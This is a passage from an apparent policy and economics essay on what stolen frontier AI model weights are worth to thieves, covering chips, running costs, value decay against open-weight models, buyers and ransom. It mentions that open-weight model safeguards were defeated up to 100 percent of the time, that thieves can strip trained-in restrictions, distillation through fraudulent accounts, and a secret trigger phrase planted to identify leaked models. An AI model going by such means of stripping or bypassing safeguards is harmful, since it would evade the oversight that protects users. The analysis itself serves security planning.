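That forecast predates a change in US policy. Since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could make it much harder to run thousands of agents abroad. It matters less to someone who needs one server, and a state would probably not put a stolen model in a foreign data centre anyway.

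Huawei's chips can already run capable models for the public. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek serves a substantial part of its V4.1 Flash traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours, the chips generated about 138 tokens per second for each request, with an average input of about 98,000 tokens. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), caching covered 97 percent of that input. DeepSeek has published the inference code, so other Chinese groups can build on it.

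This took a good deal of engineering. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that Huawei supplied the chips and basic software, while DeepSeek supplied the engineering that made them useful for its models. They consider Huawei's software mature, but Epoch AI, in an assessment of Chinese chips, called their software bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek's results support the more favourable view, at least for a company with very good engineers and a model of its own design. A stolen American model might use different techniques, and the thief's engineers would have to adapt the code to each one.

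China could therefore run a stolen frontier model for its intelligence services without much strain. Using one throughout its economy would be a much larger commitment and would compete for chips with Chinese models that already do much of the same work.

### Making the model run well

The user who loaded Kimi K3 onto 16 H200 chips had to solve several problems to get it running. The first program put 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98 GB, which left too little memory to run the model. Doubling the number of chips hardly helped. A second program worked after the user corrected two settings. The model then took 13 minutes to start up each time and produced about 17 tokens per second for a single request.

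The developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, got much higher speeds with newer chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 GB300 chips, and 370 with speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The small model has to be trained to predict the large one well, so the thief of a closed model would need to steal the matching small model or train a new one to get this speedup.

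Anyone who runs Kimi K3 also has help that a thief would lack. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists suitable chips and settings, and Moonshot has described how the model works. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, still warns that hardware alone is not enough, and credits its service's performance to work by Moonshot, Nvidia and the vLLM team.

The thief of a closed model may have to reconstruct part of its architecture. The weights reveal how many layers the model has and how large they are, but not every operation between them. Engineers can test their guesses quickly, because a model with a serious mistake in its architecture usually produces nonsense. They may not need to guess if the thief also copied the developer's code for running the model. Nevo called such missing details "small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

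The speed with which outsiders got Kimi K3 working gives his view some support. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company combined parts of two free programs to serve the model from the day of its release, on 16 B300 chips and without a partnership with Moonshot. A stolen model would take longer to get working, perhaps weeks or months, but many countries have engineers with these skills.

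A small user may spend more on salaries than on chips. Ten engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million, more than six times the rent for eight B300s. The headcount and salary are assumptions, and a state can pay less or order people to do the work. The engineers also have to keep the model's origin secret, so they can't ask for help on a public forum.

A model needs supporting software to do long tasks. An agent that writes programs, for instance, needs software that lets it open files, run tests and read the results. GMI Cloud reports that the choice of this software can change a model's score on programming tests by 10 to 26 percentage points. A developer may tune its models to work with its own software, so a thief might at first get worse results than the developer's customers. But good alternatives are freely available, and Lambda explains how to connect Kimi K3 to existing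 ones.

Some thieves would want to train the model further, to teach it a specialist subject or change how it responds to certain requests. Training all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also have to store the planned changes and a record of earlier ones. For a trillion parameters this is 16 TB, or at least 56 B300s. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, which takes little more memory than inference. The harder part may be collecting good training material and checking that the model has improved.

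### What the weights leave out

Running a model well is a much smaller task than making the next one. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A company keeps its weights on a limited number of servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

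An engineer who studies stolen weights can learn about the model's structure, and RAND notes that access to weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. But the weights don't include the training data or the code that prepared it. They also don't show which experiments failed, so a rival may repeat those failures at great expense.

This missing knowledge is valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a group that missed two years of progress, or three halvings, would need eight times as much computing power to train an equally good model. For China, which is short of chips, this knowledge could be worth more than any single set of weights.

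What a thief needs to take depends on the goal. The weights can be enough for someone who wants a particular model for a particular job. A state that wants its own companies to catch up also needs the insights behind the model, which may be easier to get by recruiting employees than by breaking into a server. An intruder who reaches the weights may also find much of the code nearby, so one operation could yield both.

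### Lessons from earlier technology thefts

Two studies of earlier technology theft show how much a thief's gain depends on being able to use what was stolen. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson examined East Germany's spying on West German industry, using records of the information that informants sent to the East German foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989. They compared the flow of information about each industry with the gap between the two countries in that industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

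The gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries about which East Germany received more information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality reports, and the benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level.

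It is hard to be sure that the information caused the improvement, because the intelligence service may have collected more for industries that were ready to use it. But the result held up when Glitz and Meyersson analysed the data in many ways. Their estimate also shows that espionage had limits, since East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany after two decades of stealing industrial secrets on a large scale.

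Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more doubtful about the value of theft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that plans are no longer enough to copy them. An imitator also needs specialised factories and the practical knowledge that engineers gain by solving problems over many years. They illustrate this complexity with the software in American fighter aircraft, which grew from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

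"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete. China had much more trouble matching the F-22, especially its jet engines, despite the internet and extensive cyber espionage. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 fighter. But the F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 only in 2017, a long delay even for a country with great resources.

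Neither study applies directly to model weights. The East German informants mostly sent information that a factory had to turn into a product, and the same is true of stolen plans for a fighter. Weights are already the finished product, so once the thief's engineers have the right software and chips, the copy gives answers as good as the original's, even if they don't understand how the developer trained it. Stealing weights is more like stealing a working aircraft than stealing its plans, except that an aircraft wears out and a thief can copy weights as often as necessary.

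Glitz and Meyersson's findings apply better to the period after the model is running. They measured the productivity of whole industries, which a stolen model will not raise until many companies have reorganised their work around it. A country that already uses advanced AI widely would find that reorganisation easier, much as East Germany gained most in its strongest industries. An intelligence service that wants help with its own operations has far fewer people to train.

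Gilli and Gilli's argument applies best to chips. Making them requires specialised machines and years of practical experience, which stealing a model does not provide. Huawei has some of China's best engineers and strong government support, but it still cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand. A state that steals weights can avoid the cost of training, but it has to run them on whatever chips it can make, buy or smuggle.

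## What are stolen weights worth to a thief, and for how long?

Even a thief with enough chips and good engineers gains nothing from stolen weights unless the model does something the thief could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Anyone can download capable models for free or pay for access to better ones. The value V in the thief's expected gain is therefore the stolen model's advantage over the best alternative, for as long as that advantage lasts.

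### Why the cost of training is a poor guide

What a developer spent on a model is a poor guide to what the stolen weights are worth to most thieves. Most would never have trained a frontier model, so the theft doesn't save them that money. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that a thief bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, and probably much more, because published training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. That is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to make the model again.

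GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, but within 21 months a stolen copy would have been worse than a model anyone could download for free. The version OpenAI released in March 2023 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scores 133.

The cost of training can also be too low an estimate of what stolen weights are worth to a thief. An intelligence service that used a stolen model for a week and found a way into a rival's military network might value that week of use at more than the developer spent on the model.

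### What a thief could do with the weights

Banerjee's list begins with selling public access to the stolen model, a use that Banerjee rejects. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might attract customers at first, but the developer could then release its own best model and undercut the thief.

Using stolen weights privately is more promising. A company that sells access to a model can log customers' requests, block harmful ones and close accounts. None of this affects a thief with a copy, who can also remove the restrictions the developer trained into the model. Banerjee's examples of what such a thief might want to do are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development.

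However, open-weight models offer the same freedom. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can run these models privately, where nobody can monitor them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 percent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that the restrictions on the other open-weight models it tested hardly got in the way. A thief therefore has no need to steal weights just to escape restrictions, and has reason to steal them only if the model can do something that free models can't.

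The Chinese military also has an alternative to stolen weights. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, researchers have found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The military can adapt those models without hiding where they came from. A stolen American model would have to be better by enough to justify the extra trouble of hiding its origin.

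Hacking is the clearest case in which stolen weights might be valuable to a thief. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An intelligence service with a copy could have searched the same software and used the flaws it found before anyone fixed them.

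That opportunity was shrinking from the start, because the thief could no longer use any flaw that defenders had fixed. Within five months, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but a thief would have had to consider how much better the stolen model was than GLM-5.3.

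Weights leave out most of what a developer knows about making models, but Banerjee suggests that a thief might get some of the developer's secrets by asking the model for them, if it was trained on internal documents or kept learning while staff used it. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that current models were trained on such secrets. Companies seldom say what internal material they train on, so outsiders can't settle the question.

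Finally, activists might publish the weights because they believe that everyone should have them. Other people would run the model, so the activists would need hardly any chips and using the weights would cost them almost nothing. Banerjee considers this very unlikely because activists usually lack the ability to carry out the theft. States are more capable but have little reason to publish, because the developer could recognise its model and publishing could seriously harm their diplomatic relations. To make the model recognisable, the developer could, for example, train it in advance to react to a secret phrase, then try that phrase on the published copy.

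### How long the advantage lasts

Stolen model weights become outdated as other models improve, whereas a bitcoin stolen in 2017 is still a bitcoin, even if its price has changed. The stolen model works as well as it did on the day of the theft, but the developer's own newer models surpass it first, and open-weight models follow. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, other people can download a model as capable as the thief's.

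*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days between the first date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the date the open model's developer published the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on November 4, 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

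A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months before a free model matched it. An activist who published the weights that day would have given the public that level of ability only 64 days early.

Other studies find longer lags. To make its estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. AISI tested hacking skills, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of GLM-5.3.

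| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure rises to six months if the open-weight model must outscore the closed one, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance. The group also warns that its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

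These lags also start when a closed model is released publicly, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals a model three months before its release, for example, could have those three months in addition to the measured lag.

The lag could grow if the few companies that publish their best weights stopped doing so, and stolen weights would then be worth more. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 but decided against it. In hacking, though, the lag has recently been shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

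### What a delay costs the thief

Suppose that a stolen model is at first worth v dollars a month more to the thief than the best free model, and that this advantage shrinks evenly to nothing over L months. A thief who starts using it at once gains

V = vL / 2

If the thief starts D months late, what remains is

V = v(L − D)² / 2L

Dividing the second formula by the first gives the share that remains, (1 − D/L)². Delay reduces this share so much because the thief loses the earliest months, when the advantage is greatest.

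If a stolen model gives a thief an advantage that begins at $10 million a month, and the lag is seven months, the top of the range for hacking, then using the model immediately is worth $35 million. After a six-month delay, the advantage has fallen to about $1.4 million a month and has one month left, so the model is worth only about $0.7 million, 98 percent less.

The table gives the share of value that remains for other lags and delays. The 12-month lag is longer than any measured lag and covers the case where the thief takes a model well before its release.

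| Lag | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| 7 months | 73% | 33% | 2% |
| 12 months | 84% | 56% | 25% |

In reality the advantage falls in steps, each time someone publishes a better open-weight model. In the extreme case, the thief keeps the full advantage until an open-weight model catches up. With a seven-month lag, a six-month delay would still remove most of the value, leaving the thief a seventh, or 14 percent, instead of 2 percent.

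A cryptocurrency thief loses much less than a weight thief by waiting six months. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, money that arrives six months late is worth about 5 percent less, ignoring any change in the price of the coins. The thief can leave bitcoin untouched until investigators lose interest, whereas a stolen model may no longer be worth running after the same wait.

A delay can begin before the theft. If a break-in takes four months to prepare and the engineers need another two to get the model working, the thief can't use the model until six months after choosing it. The thief can shorten this gap by taking the newest weights available on the day of the theft, but even those will be two months older by the time the model works.

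To stay ahead of free models, a thief would also have to steal a new model every few months. Banerjee suggests that a state might get only one chance, because AI companies would tighten security after a theft, but would not be surprised if there were many chances. North Korea could learn from 100 cryptocurrency thefts partly because the coins from each one stayed useful.

Some benefits of a stolen model outlast its advantage. If an intelligence service uses the model to steal another country's plans, it still has the plans after a better model appears. One important job in the first month could therefore justify the theft. The formula is a better guide for a thief who wants steady help with everyday work.

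Nevo raised a different objection in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He worried most that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, and a better model a few months later would not make the stolen one less dangerous. That is true, so a developer has good reason to protect even an old model until people can do the same harm with a free one. After that, someone who wants to cause that harm no longer needs to steal a model.

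### Unreleased models that speed up research

Banerjee sees considerable value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if the model makes AI research much faster. In Banerjee's example, a country that is behind steals a future OpenAI model that multiplies the speed of research by five, and uses it to catch up. The country would still benefit after other models overtook the stolen one, because by then it would have used the stolen model to build better ones of its own.

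Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is now quite strong. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, with access to some of Anthropic's internal data, METR examined the performance of released and unreleased models, Anthropic's computing power and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of that acceleration to AI.

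The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

If a stolen model multiplies a country's pace of research by m, then using it for t months gives the country (m − 1)t extra months of progress. The table shows this gain for six months of use.

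| Research pace | Progress gained in 6 months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | 11.4 months |
| 5 times (Banerjee's example) | 24 months |

Nevo said in 2024 that stealing a model might give an attacker "years of advantage". That now looks too high for a released model, since free models catch up within months. An unreleased model would have to provide something like Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, which would put the attacker two years ahead after six months of use. At METR's central estimate, getting two years ahead would take two years of use, and the stolen model would be out of date long before then.

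A thief might not get even the twofold speed-up. METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic, which has plenty of chips for experiments and staff who know its models well. A Chinese company with fewer chips could use a stolen model to think of more experiments than it could run. It would also already have AI assistants, so it would gain only the stolen model's advantage over those. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further in the next year, so stolen weights may become more valuable.

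AI companies already treat this kind of knowledge as valuable to rivals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence was about Anthropic's research, not its weights, but a rival would probably want both. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

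Mythos Preview's main attraction to a thief in April would have been its skill at hacking, which no free model could match and most people could not buy. It is a counterexample to Banerjee's suspicion that an unreleased model may not be so valuable if it does not speed up research.

### Cheaper ways to get much of the same benefit

Most criminals have little reason to steal weights when they can download a free model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an open-weight model could already let criminals direct teams of hacking agents in private. Free models can also be cheaper to run. AISI put the average cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices and counting only tasks that both models always solved.

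A paid account gives access to better models and requires no chips. The developer can see what users ask, so an account suits people whose requests look ordinary. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers there get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts, which let customers use the latest model for much less than it would cost to steal it.

AI companies can also use such accounts for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account.

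| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic identified the companies from technical records and says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It has a commercial interest in the matter and used the findings to argue for export controls. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and that Google found attempts to distil its Gemini models.

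Distillation has probably been cheap compared with the benefit. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would use 160 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the price RAND's 2024 figure implies, they would cost $800,000, less than a tenth of RAND's upper budget for an OC4 operation. The company would then have to pay for training, but it would end up with a model of its own design that it could sell openly.

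Distillation can also keep up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief with a copy of the old weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

Just Security points out that it is hard to measure from outside how much these companies gained from distillation, which depends on how well a company uses the answers it collects. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. If so, distillation has helped keep the open-weight lag short, and a company that stopped distillation of its models could make its own weights more attractive to steal.

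Unauthorised access is another substitute for stealing weights. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April could use one of the world's best hacking models without stealing a large file or finding chips to run it. Intruders can lose access at any moment, and the developer can record their requests, so this route is useful for a short job, such as examining one program for flaws, but risky for a long secret operation. Intruders do have many possible ways in. ORF Middle East reports that American companies have approved a few hundred organisations to use their most capable hacking models, and each has employees whose accounts an intruder could take over.

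| Substitute | What it lacks compared with stolen weights | Who could make do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The latest few months of progress | Most criminals, and armies doing routine work |
| Paid or fraudulent account | Privacy and freedom from restrictions | People whose requests look harmless |
| Distillation | Some of the original's ability | AI companies that can train their own models |
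| Unauthorised access | Lasting, private use | Someone with a short, urgent task |

An intelligence service may want a model to search for flaws in the software of a particular foreign ministry. Sending those requests to a closed model would reveal the target to the model's developer. Using an open-weight model would keep the target secret, but it might miss flaws that the best closed model could find. A stolen copy of the closed model could therefore be worth a great deal to the service for the six months or so before open-weight models catch up.

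If a state's AI companies are behind the frontier, they can distil a public model, but they can't buy access to one that its developer has kept for its own researchers. Unless they find another way to use that model, such as an insider's account, they would have to steal the weights or wait for the developer to release it. By then, the developer may already have used it to build a better one.

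## Who would pay for stolen weights?

A thief who has no use for a stolen model could sell it. The claim that buyers are scarce is convincing for criminals and companies, but less so for states. A thief could also try to charge people to use the model or demand a ransom from its developer.

### The possible buyers

Strategic states have the strongest reasons to buy. Banerjee guesses that some might pay $100 million or more, but gives three reasons to doubt that the weights are worth much: free models may be only a couple of months behind, the buyer could not profit from offering the model publicly, and the weights reveal little about how to build the next model. An intelligence service that only wants to use the model would hardly care about profit or building a successor. It would care more about how far behind free models are, but Epoch AI estimates that gap at six to seven months in hacking.

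A state that can steal the weights itself has little reason to pay much more than the theft would cost. If an operation costs $10 million, RAND's upper budget for OC4, and has a 50 percent chance of success, each success costs $20 million on average. With a 10 percent chance, each costs $100 million. A state would therefore pay Banerjee's price only if it doubted its own hackers, was in a hurry or wanted someone else to take the blame.

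Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy stolen weights. That may be too narrow, because a server that can run a model for one team rents for about $472,000 a year, which dozens of governments could afford. But many of those governments are American allies and would risk that relationship for a model that might soon be on public sale.

States buy stolen information. According to American prosecutors, the Chinese company i-Soon charged Chinese security agencies roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for tools that break into phones. Both prices are far below $100 million, but a frontier model could have many more uses than either product.

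Rival developers have the chips and engineers to make the most of stolen weights, but they also have a lot to lose. Chinese companies have faced public accusations even over distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models. In September 2026, American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models (*US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude*, IBTimes UK, 2026). A company with a copy of the weights would find the accusation harder to deny, because the developer could recognise its own model.

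An American rival might report the seller. When someone offered Coca-Cola's secrets to PepsiCo in 2006, PepsiCo told Coca-Cola, which went to the FBI. An undercover agent posed as a buyer, and the FBI arrested three people.

Most criminals work with much smaller sums. Kasada, which sells protection against bots, estimates in its *Q2 2026 Threat Report* that a newcomer can start running bots for $400 to $500, and that about 94 percent of the operators it can classify rent their tools instead of building them. The average price of access to a victim's network was $439 in the first half of 2026, according to the security firm Flashpoint, cited by SiliconANGLE. A large ransomware gang could pay far more, but it can also download a free model.

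The last possible buyer is the developer whose weights were stolen. It still has the model, so it would be paying the thief not to share the copy with anyone else.

| Buyer | What it could pay | What it could run | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic state | $100 million or more, on Banerjee's guess | A model for its own agencies | Diplomatic retaliation, or a file that the seller has tampered with |
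| Rival developer | Tens of millions or more | A public service, if it has enough chips | Prosecution, sanctions and lost customers |
| Criminal service operator | Usually hundreds or thousands of dollars | One server at most | Arrest, or a better model from the developer |
| The developer itself | Possibly over $100 million | The model it already has | Paying for a promise that the thief breaks |

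The amounts for rival developers and for the developer itself are rough judgements, since nobody has reported such a sale.

### Selling a secret that can be copied

Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they know it, but once they know it they have no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and economists call it Arrow's paradox of information. It applies fully to a developer's training techniques, because explaining a technique gives it away. Weights are easier to sell, because a thief can let a buyer query the model without handing over the file.

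But a seller can fake such a test. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 24 models offered by three unofficial services, which resell access to well-known models, with those of known models. Eleven failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service but about 37 percent through the resellers.

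Those resellers seem to have passed off worse models as better ones. Someone claiming to have stolen weights could instead secretly forward the buyer's questions to the developer's own service and show the buyer the genuine answers. This would not work if outsiders can't use the model. The buyer would then have no genuine answers to compare with the seller's, but could set problems that no public model can solve.

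Payment is also difficult, because neither side can take the other to court. The buyer can't safely pay in instalments as parts of the file arrive, since a model missing 10 percent of its weights won't run and the seller could keep the money without sending the rest. If the buyer pays last, the buyer could keep the file without paying. Criminals often use a trusted middleman to hold the goods and the payment, but a middleman who held the weights could copy them.

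Sellers who depend on repeat business have a reason to behave honestly. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, describes sellers of AI accounts who promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the first one. A thief with a single model to sell has less reputation to protect. Contractors such as i-Soon have more reason to be honest, since they hope to sell to the same agencies again.

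Even an honest first sale leaves the thief with a copy. Suppose that three states want a model, and that its value to each depends on how many of them have it:

| States with the model | Value to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million |
| 3 | $20 million |

After selling to one state, the thief can earn at least $20 million more from each of the others with little more effort than copying a file. The first buyer expects this and offers only $20 million, as do the others. The thief therefore earns $60 million from three sales, but could have earned $100 million from one if the buyer had believed a promise not to sell again. A buyer who thought the thief had a 50% chance of keeping that promise would offer $60 million (0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $20 million).

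How much value stolen weights lose when others also have them depends on what the buyer wants. A developer that hopes to overtake its competitors gains little from a model they also have. An intelligence service loses less if another country has the model, unless that country uses it to find and fix the software flaws the service wants to exploit.

Finding and convincing a buyer also takes time. If free models catch up after seven months and the advantage shrinks evenly, a three-month negotiation leaves a third of the original value. A state that orders the theft in advance avoids this delay and can withhold payment until its own engineers have the model running.

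Someone who sells a bitcoin has none of these problems. The blockchain shows that the coin is real, the seller can't sell it again after the transfer, and exchanges publish its price continuously. A thief may still have to accept a heavy discount. North Korea's brokers can therefore help it sell coins, but they wouldn't give it a ready market for weights.

### Running a pirate service

A thief could run the model and charge customers for each answer instead of selling the file. Large services have an advantage because a server costs the same to rent whether it is busy or idle, and they can keep theirs busy at all hours with customers around the world. They can also negotiate lower prices and spread their engineers' salaries over many more customers.

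Suppose the developer charges $5 per million tokens and the thief rents eight B300 chips for $472,000 a year. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, a server running constantly would process about 1.5 trillion tokens a year. The table shows the thief's profit after rent at three prices.

| Price per million tokens | Server always busy | Server busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $7.2 million | $0.3 million |
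| $0.75 | $0.7 million | −$0.4 million |
| $0.25 | −$0.1 million | −$0.4 million |

The table is too favorable to the thief, because the thief's engineers would struggle to match SemiAnalysis's speed. It also leaves out their pay, which would be $3 million a year for the team of ten in the earlier example.

The two lower prices are 15 and 5 percent of the official one, and customers can already get the genuine model at such prices. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login security company Okta, describes Poison Claude, a service that claims to charge 5 to 15 percent of the official price for Anthropic's models. The service gathers accounts that have free credits from a cloud company and sends its customers' requests through them. A pirate service would have to match this price while paying for its own chips.

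In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian explains how similar services in China, known as transfer stations, can charge about a tenth of the official price. They collect free credits, divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers and sometimes substitute a cheaper model. Some Chinese developers believe the operators earn their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, which other companies can use to train models, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

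A pirate service could cut its costs by running on hacked servers. Hultquist told the Financial Times that criminals and state hackers were already running their own models on companies' cloud servers, which the victims then had to pay for. But a frontier model needs a large, expensive server, and the server's owner would probably notice someone else using it. The owner or an investigator might then find the stolen weights.

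Besides undercutting the thief with its own best model, the developer could ask hosting and payment companies to cut off the service. After Okta reported Poison Claude, the internet company Cloudflare put a warning in front of Poison Claude's main site but declined to act against a second address. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. Resellers can reopen with new accounts, whereas a pirate service that lost its servers would have to find new ones.

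A pirate service could still attract customers who want a model without restrictions, especially if the developer had not released that model. But the thief would have to advertise to find enough of them, and the advertising would also alert the developer.

### Ransom

Of the possible buyers, only the developer can verify the stolen weights immediately, by comparing part of the file with its own copy. It could also lose a lot of money if the weights were published. Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month. If publication reduced such a company's revenue by 1 percent for three months, preventing it would be worth about $110 million.

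Paying a ransom would not reliably stop the weights from spreading, because the thief could keep a copy and demand more money or sell the weights anyway. When British police took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid. According to Flashpoint figures reported by SiliconANGLE, only 28 percent of ransomware victims paid in the first half of 2026, possibly a record low.

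In the best-known extortion of a company central to AI, which did not involve model weights, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in February 2022 and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. The group threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and made its driver software open source. Nvidia did not publicly agree, and the group leaked employees' login details and some of the company's technical files. If the hackers were teenagers, as Ladish and Heim suspected, a threat to publish model weights need not come from a state or from someone who hopes to sell them.

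Recent attacks on AI companies suggest other ways for criminals to make money. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions at Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. In the two intrusions, the hackers took billing information, datasets and other AI-related data. They also took secrets such as keys that give access to other systems, and criminals already know how to use or sell such keys.

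Others have attacked the model files themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports that a group called JadePuffer used a program built to destroy model files. Antipov (2026), in *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление*, puts recovery at $500,000 and months of training. The attackers don't need to copy a huge file or find a buyer. This kind of attack works best against smaller companies without good backups, since a developer with a safe second copy can restore its model.

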